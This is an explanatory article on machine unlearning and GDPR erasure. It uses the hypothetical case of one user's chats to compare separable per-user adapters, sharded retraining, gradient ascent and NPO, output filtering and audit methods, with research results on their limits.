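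Differential privacy offers firmer protection, because merging models that already have the guarantee doesn't weaken it. But Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *When Privacy Hurts Mergeability* that merging such models can greatly reduce accuracy. They trained separate models for eight language tasks with differential privacy at ε = 4. The separate models scored 80.6 points on average, while a merged model made by simply averaging their weights scored 72.6. The noise added for privacy had moved the models further from the original and made them more sensitive to changes in their weights. A training method that counteracts both effects raised the merged model's score to 73.9. The guarantee was also only example-level, meaning it protected individual training examples rather than all of a person's data together.

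None of these experiments merged adapters each trained on one person's chats. Zaman and colleagues merged whole models trained on news, while Ran and colleagues detected the training texts of individual LoRA adapters. How detectable Mara's messages are in merged model 2 is therefore unknown. The company could find out by measuring the loss on her messages in that model and in a new merge of the other 49 adapters. If it makes both merges the same way, any difference in loss comes from her adapter.

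## Removing one user's influence from the weights

Mara has asked the company to erase her data. It has found her adapter, her messages in set 12 and the names of the models trained on those messages. For each model, the company has up to six choices.

| Choice | What the company does | Cost | Effect on the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a separate file | Erases Mara's adapter | Seconds | Removes her influence completely if her data went nowhere else |
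| Retrain | Repeats the fine-tuning without her messages | More than three weeks for shared model 5 | Removes her influence completely |
| Retrain one shard | Repeats only the part of the training that used her messages | About a day with 20 shards | Removes her influence completely, if the company divided its data before training |
| Unlearn approximately | Trains the finished model further to make her messages less probable | Minutes to hours | Reduces her influence by an uncertain amount |
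| Block outputs | Checks answers and rewrites those that reveal her data | Some extra computing for every answer | None |
| Exclude her from future training | Deletes her messages and leaves them out of later runs | Little | None on finished models |

### Keeping each user in a separate file

Deleting a file is enough only if the company never used the person's data in any weights outside it. Schneider and colleagues, who work at Microsoft AI, designed their Separable Expert Architecture (April 2026) to meet this condition. It has three layers:

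- **A base model**, which all users share. Its weights stay frozen, so nothing a user does changes them.
- **Expert adapters**, which all users also share. The researchers trained four of them with LoRA on existing collections of examples about security, programming, databases and general tasks.
- **A folder for each user**, of 2 to 5 megabytes, which holds everything the system has learned about that person.

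The folder contains a short list of numbers that records which experts the user tends to need. It also contains a set of "steering vectors" that shift the style of the answers, for example toward more formal or technical language, and a small personal adapter of rank 4 for habits that the other two don't capture. The researchers trained the adapter on pairs of answers, one of which the user would prefer, while keeping all the shared weights fixed.

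When a user asks a question, a small program called a router first decides how much weight to give each expert. The system then adjusts those weights for the user:

adjusted weight = router's weight + 0.5 × user's preference

The system sets negative results to zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1. Suppose a version for translators gives its medical expert a weight of 0.30, and Mara's preference for that expert is 0.2. Her preference raises the weight to 0.40, and rescaling lowers it to about 0.36. The system then combines the experts with her personal adapter, adds her steering vectors to the model's internal numbers at three layers, and writes the answer.

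To delete a user, the company follows three steps:

1. It runs the system without loading the user's folder and compares the answers with stored answers from a system that has no personalization.
2. It overwrites the folder with zeros and deletes it.
3. It records the deletion, the result of the comparison and the time.

The comparison uses KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero if they are identical. Here the distributions are the token frequencies in the answers. The model's output is partly random, so even two runs of the same system diverge by about 0.15 in these experiments. A check passes if the divergence is at most twice that, or about 0.30.

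### Results and limits of the separable design

Schneider and colleagues tested the design on two models, Phi-3.5-mini with 3.8 billion weights and Llama-3.1 with 8 billion.

| | Phi-3.5-mini | Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Checks passed | 81.9% | 89.2% |
| Checks passed with a stricter limit (1.5 times the noise) | 51.3% | 60.0% |
| Checks passed with a looser limit (3 times the noise) | 97.1% | 99.4% |
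| Average divergence without the folder | 0.217 | 0.212 |
| Contamination between users | 0.009 | 0.049 |
| Words matching the user's style, per answer | 1.71 | 0.63 |

Contamination measures how much more alike two users' answers are than their shared base model and experts would explain. A value of 0.05 or less suggests that one user's folder has almost no effect on another user's answers.

The researchers attribute the failed checks to randomness in the answers, not to any remaining trace of the user. The design supports this, since the system had not loaded the folder and the shared weights had not been trained on user data. Their statistical argument is weaker. They report that divergences ranged from 0 to 0.30 for passing checks and from 0.30 to 0.94 for failing ones, with no ambiguous cases between. But the limit was about 0.30, so any set of results would divide there. The pass rates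 also rise smoothly as the limit is relaxed, with no sign of two distinct groups. A better control would be to run the same check on a system that had never had the user. If that also failed in 11% to 18% of cases, randomness would be enough to explain the failures.

The check also can't detect personal data in the shared weights. Suppose an engineer mistakenly trained the medical expert on Mara's chats, and the company then refreshed its stored answers, as the protocol requires after an expert changes. Both sides of the comparison would now contain her influence, so the check would pass. The guarantee therefore depends on training records showing that user data never reached the shared layers.

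The experiments were also easy because the four users were synthetic and each had a different field, such as security or data analysis. Two dental translators with different habits would be a harder test of whether the system keeps users apart. The personalization was modest. For the general user, an answer contained on average only 0.21 or 0.28 words from the list describing that user's style, and a matching word doesn't prove that the style was right. Schneider and colleagues present the modest personalization as a trade-off for a small file that the company can delete. They didn't test larger personal adapters or measure what each part of the folder contributes.

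Deleting the folder removes the user from the running system, but not from copies elsewhere. The company may be able to rebuild the adapter from the chat log and the pairs of answers used to train it. A backup may hold the whole folder. A thief who copied the folder could load it into a downloaded copy of the same base model, so Schneider and colleagues call for encryption and access controls. If the company encrypts each folder with a separate key, it can destroy that key when the user leaves, which would also make encrypted copies in backups unreadable.

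Companies can't apply the design to models they have already trained on users' chats. It could replace Mara's adapter, but it wouldn't help with shared model 5. Schneider and colleagues also suggest updating the experts later from users' interactions, with differential privacy. That would again put a limited amount of users' influence into shared weights, and deleting a folder would no longer remove all of it.

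### Retraining without the user

The most certain way to remove Mara's influence from shared model 5 is to retrain it without her messages. The company removes her 2,600 messages from set 12, goes back to the model as it was before fine-tuning, and fine-tunes it again on the rest. Since her messages are less than 0.01% of the set, the new run takes as long as the old one, which lasted from February 20 to March 15. The company must also rebuild any model it has since made from shared model 5.

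Training involves random choices, such as the order of the messages, and even two runs on identical data end with different weights. So retraining without Mara's data doesn't produce the old weights minus her contribution. *Machine Unlearning* (2019), an influential early paper on the subject, therefore counts a method as unlearning if it is exactly as likely to produce any given model as training without the person's data would be. A model trained without Mara's data might look much like one trained with it, so nobody can tell from the weights alone whether the company has complied.

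Exact removal covers only Mara's own messages. *Inference-time Unlearning Using Conformal Prediction* (2026) points out that a model may still reveal confidential information that can be inferred from other people's data. For example, if Mara's brother uses the same assistant, his account of their quarrel stays in the training set.

### The cost of retraining one shard

*Machine Unlearning* proposes a way to make exact retraining cheaper, called SISA, which stands for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training. The company has to set it up before the first training run:

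1. It divides the training data into parts, called shards.
2. It trains a separate model on each shard, without passing anything from one model to another.
3. Within each shard, it adds the data in slices and saves a copy of the model before each new slice.
4. To answer a question, it runs all the models and combines their results, by a vote or by averaging their probabilities.

When someone leaves, the company retrains only the model whose shard contained that person's data. With 20 shards, Mara's company would have about 500 users and 1.5 million messages in each shard. Removing her data's influence would mean repeating 5% of the training, which would take a little over a day instead of 23 days.

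The saving shrinks quickly when many people leave, because their data is spread over many shards. If S is the number of shards and K the number of people leaving, the expected number of shards to retrain is:

S × (1 − (1 − 1/S)^K)

The term (1 − 1/S)^K is the chance that a particular shard contains none of the K people's data. With 20 shards and 30 people, it is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%, so the company should expect to retrain about 79% of the shards.

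| People leaving | Shards to retrain, out of 20 | Training time, if a full run takes 23 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.2 days |
| 5 | 4.5 | 5 days |
| 10 | 8.0 | 9 days |
| 30 | 15.7 | 18 days |
| 60 | 19.1 | 22 days |

The paper finds the benefit ends at about three requests per shard, or 60 requests in total here. The table assumes the company handles the requests together. If it retrained a shard after each of 30 requests, it would need about 35 days, longer than a full run. Under the GDPR, the company normally has one month to respond to a request, so it could collect requests for a few weeks and process them in one batch.

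The company also has to assign whole users to shards. If it shuffled individual messages, Mara's 2,600 messages would almost certainly land in all 20 shards, and removing just her data would require a full retraining. The paper's calculation doesn't show this problem because each request in it concerns a single item of data in one shard.

Slices save less than shards. If Mara's messages are in the last of ten slices, the company can start from a copy saved shortly before the end. If they are in the first, it has to repeat everything. For one person in a random slice, the expected share of the shard's training to repeat is:

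2/3 + 1/(3 × number of slices)

With ten slices, this is 70%. More slices can't bring it below two thirds, and each one adds another saved copy to store.

Each SISA model learns from less data, which can make its answers worse. *Machine Unlearning* tested SISA on simple records and images, not language models. On simple tasks, accuracy fell by more than 5 percentage points with more than 20 shards. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, an ordinary model had the right category among its first five guesses 92.87% of the time. When the SISA models voted on the answer, that rate fell by 16 points on average. Averaging the models' probabilities instead reduced the drop to about 12 points.

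Accuracy fell much less when the models already had general training. With ten shards and models pretrained on ImageNet, accuracy on a second image collection fell by about four points when only the model's first guess counted, and by less than one point when any of its first five guesses could be correct. Mara's company is closer to this case, since it starts from a pretrained language model and only fine-tunes it on chats.

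Running 20 full language models for every answer would be expensive. The company could instead fine-tune one adapter per shard and average the 20 adapters into one. After a removal, it would retrain the affected adapter and average all 20 again. The removal would still be exact as long as the company kept all 20 adapters and never trained the merged model further. The company would have to test how well the merged model answers.

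If the company can predict who will leave, perhaps people on a free trial, it can put their data in a few small shards. *Machine Unlearning* simulated this with three countries whose residents made deletion requests at different rates. This meant retraining on fewer items, but accuracy fell from 95.7% to 94.4%. The paper warns that grouping people this way could make predictions less fair. For example, if members of a minority ask for deletion more often, their data would end up in the smallest shards.

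### Gradient ascent and negative preference optimization

Mara's company didn't use shards, so it may try approximate unlearning, which changes the finished model with some further training. The simplest method is gradient ascent. Ordinary training makes a text more probable, and gradient ascent makes it less probable by running the same procedure in reverse. If D is the set of texts to forget, the software minimizes:

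gradient ascent loss = average over D of log p(text)

Here p is the probability the model assigns to the text. As p approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit, so the loss has no minimum at which training would stop.

Gradient ascent makes this worse because it pushes hardest on tokens that the model already gives a very low probability. Like ordinary training, it changes a token's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the token's probability, but it lowers the score instead of raising it. It therefore keeps changing the weights long after the model has stopped producing Mara's messages, and everyone else's answers depend on those same weights.

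Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) found in *Negative Preference Optimization* that gradient ascent briefly made the model more like one retrained without the data. Then the quality of the forgetting and the model's general usefulness both fell sharply, and it wrote gibberish, a failure they called catastrophic collapse. Stopping at the right moment would help, but that moment varied from case to case with no clear pattern.

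Their alternative, negative preference optimization (NPO), compares the model with its own earlier version:

NPO loss = (2/β) × average over D of log(1 + (p_new/p_old)^β)

p_old is the probability of the text before unlearning, p_new is the current one, and β is a setting that the developer chooses. This loss can't fall below zero. Its slope equals the slope of the gradient ascent loss multiplied by a factor that depends on the ratio r = p_new/p_old:

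factor = 2r^β / (1 + r^β)

| Probability of the text compared with before | Push under gradient ascent | Factor under NPO, with β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1 | 1 |
| One tenth | 1 | 0.18 |
| One hundredth | 1 | 0.02 |

NPO makes smaller updates on texts that the model has largely forgotten. With a very small β, the factor that scales these updates stays close to 1, and NPO behaves like gradient ascent.

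Developers usually add a second term, which penalizes the model for getting worse on data it should keep:

total loss = forget loss + λ × retain loss

For shared model 5, the company would use Mara's messages as the forget set and a sample of other users' chats as the retain set. It therefore needs to keep set 12, which holds her messages, until the unlearning and any tests are finished.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on TOFU, a set of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. They trained a Llama-2 with 7 billion weights on all 200, then tried to make it forget some of them. When they removed 20, only NPO with a retain term kept the model useful and produced answers that a statistical test couldn't distinguish from those of a model retrained without those 20.

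The model typically answered questions about the forgotten authors in fluent sentences with false details. This counts as success in the experiment because a retrained model does the same, but it may be a new problem for a real person. If someone asks shared model 5 what Mara takes for her migraines, a made-up answer could be as unwelcome to her as the true one.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

NPO did less well on longer, more realistic texts. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang, 2026) compared several methods on news articles and Harry Potter books, using models with 7 billion weights. It measured how much of the text a model was meant to forget the model could still reproduce word for word, how many questions about that text it could answer, and how well it answered questions about texts it should remember. The table shows the results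 for the news articles, including times on one graphics processor.

| Method | Forgotten text, word for word | Forgotten text, questions | Kept text, questions | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 57.3 | 66.5 | 54.9 | |
| Retraining without the articles | 20.3 | 32.6 | 55.3 | |
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 minutes |
| NPO alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 minutes |
| NPO with a retain term | 6.3 | 51.8 | 44.4 | 68 minutes |
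| SimNPO, a simpler version of NPO | 8.0 | 45.8 | 37.0 | 31 minutes |
| MASC, their own method | 1.1 | 19.4 | 23.1 | 2 minutes |

The retrained model is the target, and it scores well above zero on the forgotten articles because it can get some phrases and answers right without training on those articles. Gradient ascent and NPO alone reached zero only because they ruined the model. NPO with a retain term greatly reduced word-for-word copying but left most of the knowledge in place. MASC removed more than it should have, and the model lost over half of its score on the articles meant to be kept.

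When tested on books, MASC came close to matching retraining. It scored 30.9 on questions about the forgotten text, compared with 30.3 for retraining, and 65.3 on the kept text, compared with 68.7. A company can't assume that a method that worked on books will work on its users' chats.

MASC compares the model's score for each token of a text the model should forget with its scores for the most likely alternatives. It lowers the original token's score only where that token still dominates, and stops once few enough tokens do. This also limits the chance that the model will copy the text exactly. Suppose one of Mara's messages has 50 tokens, and the model gives at least 40 of them a probability of no more than one half. The chance that it reproduces the whole message from the same starting point is then at most 0.5⁴⁰, or less than one in a trillion. The limit doesn't apply to paraphrases,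 so the model might still reveal which tablets Mara takes.

Di Gennaro and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of several sizes on TOFU and found that the larger ones memorized more, especially exact wording. After unlearning with MASC or SimNPO, remaining memorization was similar at all sizes, and the larger models kept more of their other abilities.

Tests of single facts show the same trade-off. In *ZeroUnlearn* (2026), gradient ascent raised the perplexity of Llama-3.1 from 7.48 to over 1,000, which made it useless for writing. The paper's own method kept perplexity between 7.9 and 8.2. That method reduced the model's score on the facts it was meant to forget from 27.7 to zero on one dataset, but only from 40.7 to 31.4 on another.

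It is hard to say which method is best because researchers often test new methods on different datasets and with different measures, as *OpenUnlearning* (2025) points out. Most of the results above come from models with 7 or 8 billion weights. *ConceptGuard* (2026) tests unlearning on models with up to 32 billion, still far fewer than the largest models have. The open problems listed in the survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) include guaranteeing that a model has forgotten the data and applying unlearning to models with billions or trillions of weights.

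Removing a person is also harder than removing a list of texts. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes forgetting particular passages from forgetting everything about a person or thing. Developers usually attempt the second by collecting texts about the subject and unlearning those. But facts about one person are connected to facts about others, so a model that forgets Mara's side of the quarrel may also forget things about her brother. Requests also arrive one after another, and *SoK* (2025), a review of the field, lists repeated unlearning as an unsolved problem. Unlearned knowledge can also return later.

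### Blocking answers

Blocking controls what users see without changing the weights. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions*, add a small corrector to an existing model. After the model drafts an answer, software searches a list of information to be forgotten and gives the corrector any entries related to the draft. The corrector checks whether the draft reveals any of that information and rewrites it if so. The company can add new requests to the list without further training.

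This makes blocking the fastest response when a model's output is already revealing Mara's migraines to strangers, but it is a poor way to carry out an erasure request, because the corrector needs a list of what to hide. The company would have to keep an entry such as "Mara takes these tablets for migraines", which is the kind of record she asked it to erase. It could store a scrambled code of her exact sentences instead, but this wouldn't match a paraphrase.

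Like any filter, the corrector protects her only where it runs, so it doesn't help if someone copies the weights or an employee uses the model for another product. The company could reasonably use blocking while it retrains the model, then delete the entry.

### Is excluding the user from later training enough?

Companies usually do less than any of this. Anthropic, for example, says that chats remain in finished models after a user opts out. Kota, a senior product manager at Microsoft, defends the general practice in *Why erasure requests don't require model retraining*, an article for the IAPP, a professional association for privacy workers. Kota says privacy teams delete the source data everywhere they store it and exclude the person from later training, fine-tuning and feedback, but don't retrain models that have already learned from the data.

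Kota mainly argues that a company can guarantee exclusion and let auditors check it, while unlearning isn't yet reliable enough for legal compliance. Retraining for one person would also bring that person little benefit, because their influence is spread over billions of weights. The argument holds only if the training was lawful, the request comes from a single person, and tests show that the model doesn't memorize or leak data. If any of these conditions fails, the company should again consider replacing the model. Kota acknowledges that no regulator has yet tested this position in an enforcement case.

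Schneider and colleagues give the main objection in their paper's introduction, using the example of an assistant that has learned a user's medical vocabulary through fine-tuning. Even if the source data is deleted at the user's request, a membership test could still show that it was in the training set, and someone might extract specific examples from the model.

How strong each side's argument is depends on the model. Dilution is a reasonable argument for shared model 5, where a single message from Mara is probably undetectable. It doesn't apply to her adapter, which was trained only on her data. It is also weak for a user who repeated one odd remark forty times.

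Mara's company would have trouble meeting the condition about lawful training, because the run for shared model 5 continued after she withdrew her consent. If the March 20 run also used her messages, replacing that model would again be an option to consider, even under Kota's argument.

Exclusion is enough if the finished weights no longer contain personal data about the user. Otherwise, the company needs an exception to the right to erasure. The GDPR's exceptions cover free expression, legal duties, public health, archiving and research, and legal claims, but not data that is merely expensive to remove. A company that relies on exclusion alone should therefore be able to prove that its model is anonymous, at least in relation to the person asking.

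Excluding a person's data from future training eventually removes their influence only if the company starts its next model from weights that were never trained on that data. If it makes shared model 6 by training shared model 5 further, Mara's influence carries over even though none of her messages are in the new training set. The same applies if it trains the new model on the old one's answers. The company can solve this by training each new version from the original model and setting a date to retire the previous version.

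### Europe's 2025 review of erasure requests

Exclusion also requires the company to find and delete all the source data, which many organizations struggle to do. The EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) summarizes a 2025 review in which 32 European data-protection authorities examined how organizations handle erasure requests, with responses from 764 organizations. Almost two thirds of the authorities rated compliance as average, and a few rated it as high.

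The review identified seven recurring problems, all of which concern ordinary records and procedures, not the weights of AI models. Several would also undermine the exclusion of a user from training:

- **Missing procedures.** Seventeen authorities found organizations with no procedure for erasure requests, or with an incomplete or outdated one. Some organizations couldn't locate all the data a request covered, and one assumed that emails didn't count. Others let people delete an account or app, kept the data in their internal systems, and treated this as erasure.
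- **Backups.** Half of the authorities that responded had concerns about backups. Many organizations simply waited for a new backup to overwrite the old one.
- **Weak anonymization.** Organizations often anonymized data instead of deleting it, but some only masked parts of it or replaced names with codes.

The remaining problems were poor staff training, too little information for the people making requests, misuse of the legal exceptions, and unclear storage periods.

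These findings don't show how AI companies in particular behave. More than half of the answers came from public bodies, and about 70% of the organizations received fewer than ten requests a year. The authorities had contacted 7,943 organizations, and the EDPB suggests that fear of an investigation may have kept some from replying. If so, the organizations that answered may be better prepared than those that didn't.

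Weak anonymization is the most serious of these problems for training data. If Mara's company answers her request by replacing her name with a code in set 12, her messages stay in the set, and the next training run will use them unless someone uses that code to filter them out.

Some organizations in the review tested their staff with fake erasure requests. Mara's company could run a similar test on its training process by creating an account for an invented user, adding distinctive messages to the training data, closing the account, and searching the next training set for those messages before the run begins.

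## Checking whether the removal worked

Suppose Mara's company uses negative preference optimization to remove what shared model 5 learned from her 2,600 messages, then tells her that the removal is complete. The model no longer names her tablets when someone asks. The information may be gone, or the model may still contain it and just be less likely to output it.

### What counts as success

The usual standard for successful unlearning is that nobody can tell the unlearned model from one trained without the person's data. Training is partly random, so the standard compares probabilities. Let U be the model the company gets by training on Mara's messages and then unlearning them, and R the model it would get by training without them. The unlearning is (ε, δ)-certified if, for every set S of possible models:

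Pr[U in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[R in S] + δ

Pr[R in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[U in S] + δ

*Rewind-to-Delete* (2024) uses ε and δ as in differential privacy, where ε limits what a model can reveal about a person and δ allows for exceptions. If both are zero, the unlearning is exact. In unlearning, however, one of the two models being compared has trained on the data and then undergone a procedure meant to remove its influence.

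Suppose S is the set of models that name Mara's tablets when asked, and 10% of retrained models do so by luck. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.001, at most about 11% of unlearned models may name the tablets. By the second inequality, at least about 9% must name them. A model that always refuses to discuss Mara's tablets therefore fails, because its refusal shows that someone asked for a deletion.

In *Position*, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue that researchers should call a method unlearning only if they judge it by comparison with retraining. They would use other names for training a model to refuse questions, filtering its answers or overwriting a fact.

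An auditor can test a company's claim that its ε is small. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) describes a test that repeats training and unlearning many times. In each run, the software picks half of a set of candidate batches at random, trains a model on them together with the rest of the data, and then unlearns them. The auditor sees only the final model and guesses which candidate batches it was trained on. If enough guesses are right, the true ε must be above a certain value.

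For methods with a mathematical guarantee, this value was very small. For methods without one, including gradient ascent, it often exceeded 50 or 60. At ε = 50, an outcome can be 5 × 10²¹ times as likely with one model as with the other, so a guarantee at that level is worthless. A small value doesn't prove a claim, though, since a better guesser might get a higher one. The experiments used images and Shakespeare's text. Most existing guarantees assume a loss function with a single lowest point, which language models don't have.

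### Why the comparison model is usually missing

To check shared model 5 against this standard, the company would need a model trained without Mara's data, and preferably several, since the standard compares probabilities. But the company chose unlearning to avoid another 23-day training run. If it had retrained, it could use the new model instead of shared model 5.

Some unlearning methods can't reliably match a retrained model. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, fine-tuned copies of the same model on the same four datasets in different orders, then had each copy unlearn the same dataset. With gradient ascent on an 8-billion-weight Llama model, the average log-probability of the unwanted answers fell by 14.9 if the model had learned that dataset first, but by only 2.9 if it had learned it last. A method that uses only the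 data to be forgotten and ignores the order of training can't turn all these copies into the same retrained model.

Mara's chats were part of the last training that shared model 5 received, and data from the last training was usually the slowest to unlearn. Yu and colleagues' argument doesn't cover methods that also use data the model should keep, and her company's method would probably use such data.

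### What each check can miss

The easiest check is to ask the model about Mara. If it names her tablets much more often than the original model does, the removal has failed. If it doesn't, a differently worded question may still draw out the answer. *OpenUnlearning* cites an experiment in which paraphrasing the questions raised unlearned models' scores tenfold. A filter can also hide an answer that the weights still contain.

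A membership test measures the model's loss instead of checking its answers. An AUC close to 0.5 for Mara's messages against unused ones does not guarantee that the model has forgotten them, as *Deletion You Can Check* (Gulati and Wunder, 2026) shows. Gulati and Wunder fine-tuned two small models on 1,000 texts, picked 200 of these for deletion, and retrained the models without them. The AUC for the retrained models should then have been about 0.5.

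With scientific abstracts, the AUC was 0.47 for both models. With book excerpts, it was 0.12 for one and 0.26 for the other, so even a perfect deletion would have failed the test. The comparison excerpts came from a different group of books, and the test was probably detecting that difference. With unused excerpts from the same group, the second model's AUC rose from 0.26 to 0.52.

A damaged model can also pass the test. Gulati and Wunder tried gradient ascent at seven strengths, and at four of them the average AUC was close enough to 0.5 to pass. But at all four, perplexity on the texts the model should have kept was at least 12 times as high as before. The test could no longer separate deleted texts from new ones because the model had become bad at predicting text in general.

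They therefore required an unlearned model to meet several conditions at once:

- The AUC is between 0.45 and 0.55.
- The loss on the deleted texts changes by at least half as much as it does with retraining.
- The loss on the kept texts changes by no more than a fifth of that amount.
- Perplexity rises by no more than 10%.

Exact retraining passed this audit on the abstracts with the model used. Three approximate methods, including versions of gradient ascent and negative preference optimization, failed the same test at every setting tried. The models had only 1 to 1.5 billion weights, so the methods might do better on larger ones.

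Mara's company could run a similar comparison at small scale. It could fine-tune one copy of the original model on a few hundred users' chats and another copy without some of those users, then try its unlearning method on the first copy. If the method fails, the company has little reason to trust it on shared model 5, and even if it works, it might still fail on a larger model with far more data. The company should also measure the effect of an ordinary update. In Gulati and Wunder's experiment on the abstracts, training on 200 new texts deleted nothing but still produced 13% of the change in loss that retraining did.

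An audit of logs and files can catch mistakes that tests of the weights miss, such as a company unlearning the right messages but still running the old model. But it can miss copies that nobody recorded, and a dishonest company can falsify a log. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, explain how. Each training step uses the average gradient of a batch, and a different batch can have almost the same average. In the log, the company could replace every batch containing Mara's messages with one that doesn't contain them. An inspector who recomputed the logged steps would get practically the same weights.

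Thudi and colleagues conclude that a company can't prove unlearning from a model's weights alone. It has to show that it carried out a suitable procedure, perhaps with verifiable computation, which lets an outsider confirm that a computer ran a particular program.

### How TOFU and MUSE measure forgetting

Since 2024, researchers have relied heavily on two benchmarks to compare unlearning methods. *TOFU* (2024) is the set of questions about invented authors on which Zhang, Lin and colleagues tested negative preference optimization. No model could know these authors before fine-tuning. For each question about a forgotten author, the software calculates:

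truth ratio = average probability of several wrong answers / probability of a reworded correct answer

It adjusts both probabilities for answer length. A model that knows the author should have a low ratio. The software uses a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures how far apart two distributions are, to compare the unlearned model's ratios with those of a model trained without the forgotten authors. A p-value above 0.05 counts as success, according to *Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2024).

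This rule is lenient because a high p-value means only that the test found no clear difference. The test measures the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. With 40 questions, a gap of up to about 30 percentage points passes, and with 400 questions, up to about 10. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) reports that the result also depends heavily on whether the correct answer appears in its original or its reworded form.

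*MUSE* (2024) supplied the news articles and Harry Potter books on which Di Gennaro and colleagues compared methods. *Towards Robust Knowledge Unlearning* (2024) lists its six criteria:

- The model doesn't reproduce the forgotten text word for word.
- It can't answer questions about that text.
- A membership test doesn't reveal the text.
- The model still performs well on the data it should keep.
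- The method works for forget sets of different sizes.
- It works for repeated requests.

For the first criterion, the software gives the model the beginning of a text and measures how much its continuation overlaps with the real one, using a score called ROUGE. For the second, it uses ROUGE to compare the model's answers with the correct ones. Yoon and colleagues object that MUSE treats lower scores as better on both criteria, without comparing them with a retrained model's scores. A model that refuses every question can therefore look ideal. Yet in the news test, even the retrained model scored well above zero.

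The 2025 study *OpenUnlearning* tested the measures themselves on 30 models that had learned certain facts and 30 that hadn't. ROUGE separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.79, which means that in about one comparison in five, it scored a model that had never learned the facts higher than one that had.

### When removed knowledge returned

Companies often compress a finished model by storing each weight in fewer bits, a process called quantization. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* that this can undo unlearning. When they tested unlearning methods that try to preserve a model's other abilities, the models retained on average 21% of the knowledge they should have lost. After compression to four bits, they retained 83%.

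The paper's explanation is rounding. The gap between neighboring values that the compressed model can store is:

step = largest weight in the block / 2^(number of bits − 1)

If a model's largest weight is 0.8, four-bit compression stores weights in steps of 0.1, and eight-bit compression in steps of 0.00625. Suppose unlearning moves a weight from 0.23 to 0.22. Four-bit compression rounds both values to 0.2, so the change disappears. Eight-bit compression stores them as about 0.231 and 0.219, so the change survives. Developers keep unlearning changes small to avoid damaging the model, so compression can easily erase them.

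Later results vary. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) also found the worst losses at four bits and much smaller ones at eight. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), four-bit compression did not restore what had been removed, but further training did. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) concludes that the risk depends on the benchmark and the unlearning method.

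Newer methods try to make unlearning survive compression. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) describes one that reduces the return of forgotten knowledge by perturbing only about 0.1% of the weights during unlearning. Di Gennaro and colleagues compressed models unlearned with their MASC method to four bits. After compression, the score on questions about forgotten news articles rose from 19.4 to 28.8, still below the retrained model's 32.6. The score on questions about forgotten books fell.

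Further training can also bring knowledge back. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) made a model unlearn a set of facts, retrained it on four fifths of them, and tested it on the rest. The facts were largely unrelated, so relearning some shouldn't have helped the model guess the others. Yet for facts learned in pretraining, the retrained model reached at least 88% of the accuracy of a model that had never unlearned them. Most of the information must still have been in the weights.

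The result was better for invented birthdays that the researchers had taught the model by fine-tuning. With two of the three unlearning methods, the model recovered less than 35% of the accuracy, which is close to guessing. With the third, recovery was again high. This is encouraging for Mara, whose messages also entered shared model 5 through fine-tuning, but it's only one dataset.

Further training can bring back forgotten facts even when the new data contains none of them. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) reports that, in experiments on biology knowledge, 100 training steps on ordinary web text usually restored performance completely. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) also found that harmless, separate data could revive forgotten content.

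A company can therefore accidentally undo its own unlearning. If Mara's company compresses shared model 5 or trains it further, it should repeat its checks on the new version. Ideally, it would also put a small retrained model through the same compression or training and see whether that model starts to name her tablets too.

### What a clean test result is worth

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that the unlearning failed, and a membership test on one of Mara's messages finds nothing. The test catches 40% of members and wrongly flags 1% of non-members. It therefore comes out clean in 60% of failed removals and 99% of successful ones:

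chance of failure after a clean result = (0.5 × 0.60) / (0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.99) ≈ 0.38

The suspicion falls only to 38%, the same figure as for an unflagged chat when half of the chats are members. With the same false positive rate, other tests would give:

| Members the test catches | Chance of failure after a clean result |
|---|---|
| 1.8%, as with the rank-8 adapters tested by Chen and colleagues | 49.8% |
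| 40% | 38% |
| 90% | 9% |
| 99% | 1% |

If the results were independent, five clean results from the 40% test would reduce the chance of missing a failure to about 8%. But the company unlearned all of Mara's messages in the same run, so a test that misses one is likely to miss others for the same reason. The 40% also comes from models that hadn't unlearned anything. Unlearning raises the loss on her messages, and the test relies on low loss to detect them, so it would probably catch fewer failures here.

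### Does unlearning deliver what the law expects?

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024), a paper by more than thirty computer scientists and lawyers, distinguishes removing data's influence on a model from suppressing certain outputs. Policymakers may expect one method to achieve both, but the paper argues that neither guarantees the other. A model that avoids the subject of Mara's migraines may still contain what it learned from her messages, and even a model retrained without those messages may guess that she has migraines from what it learned about other people.

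It is also unclear what to remove. Bogen and colleagues ask whether a request to delete someone's photographs covers a family photograph, or one with the person in the background. Mara's company would face the same question about her brother's messages. Removing more data protects her better, but it may delete what her brother wanted to keep and make the model worse for others.

Bogen and colleagues don't expect the technology to improve much soon. They advise judges and regulators to decide what reasonable best efforts would be in each context rather than demand perfect results.

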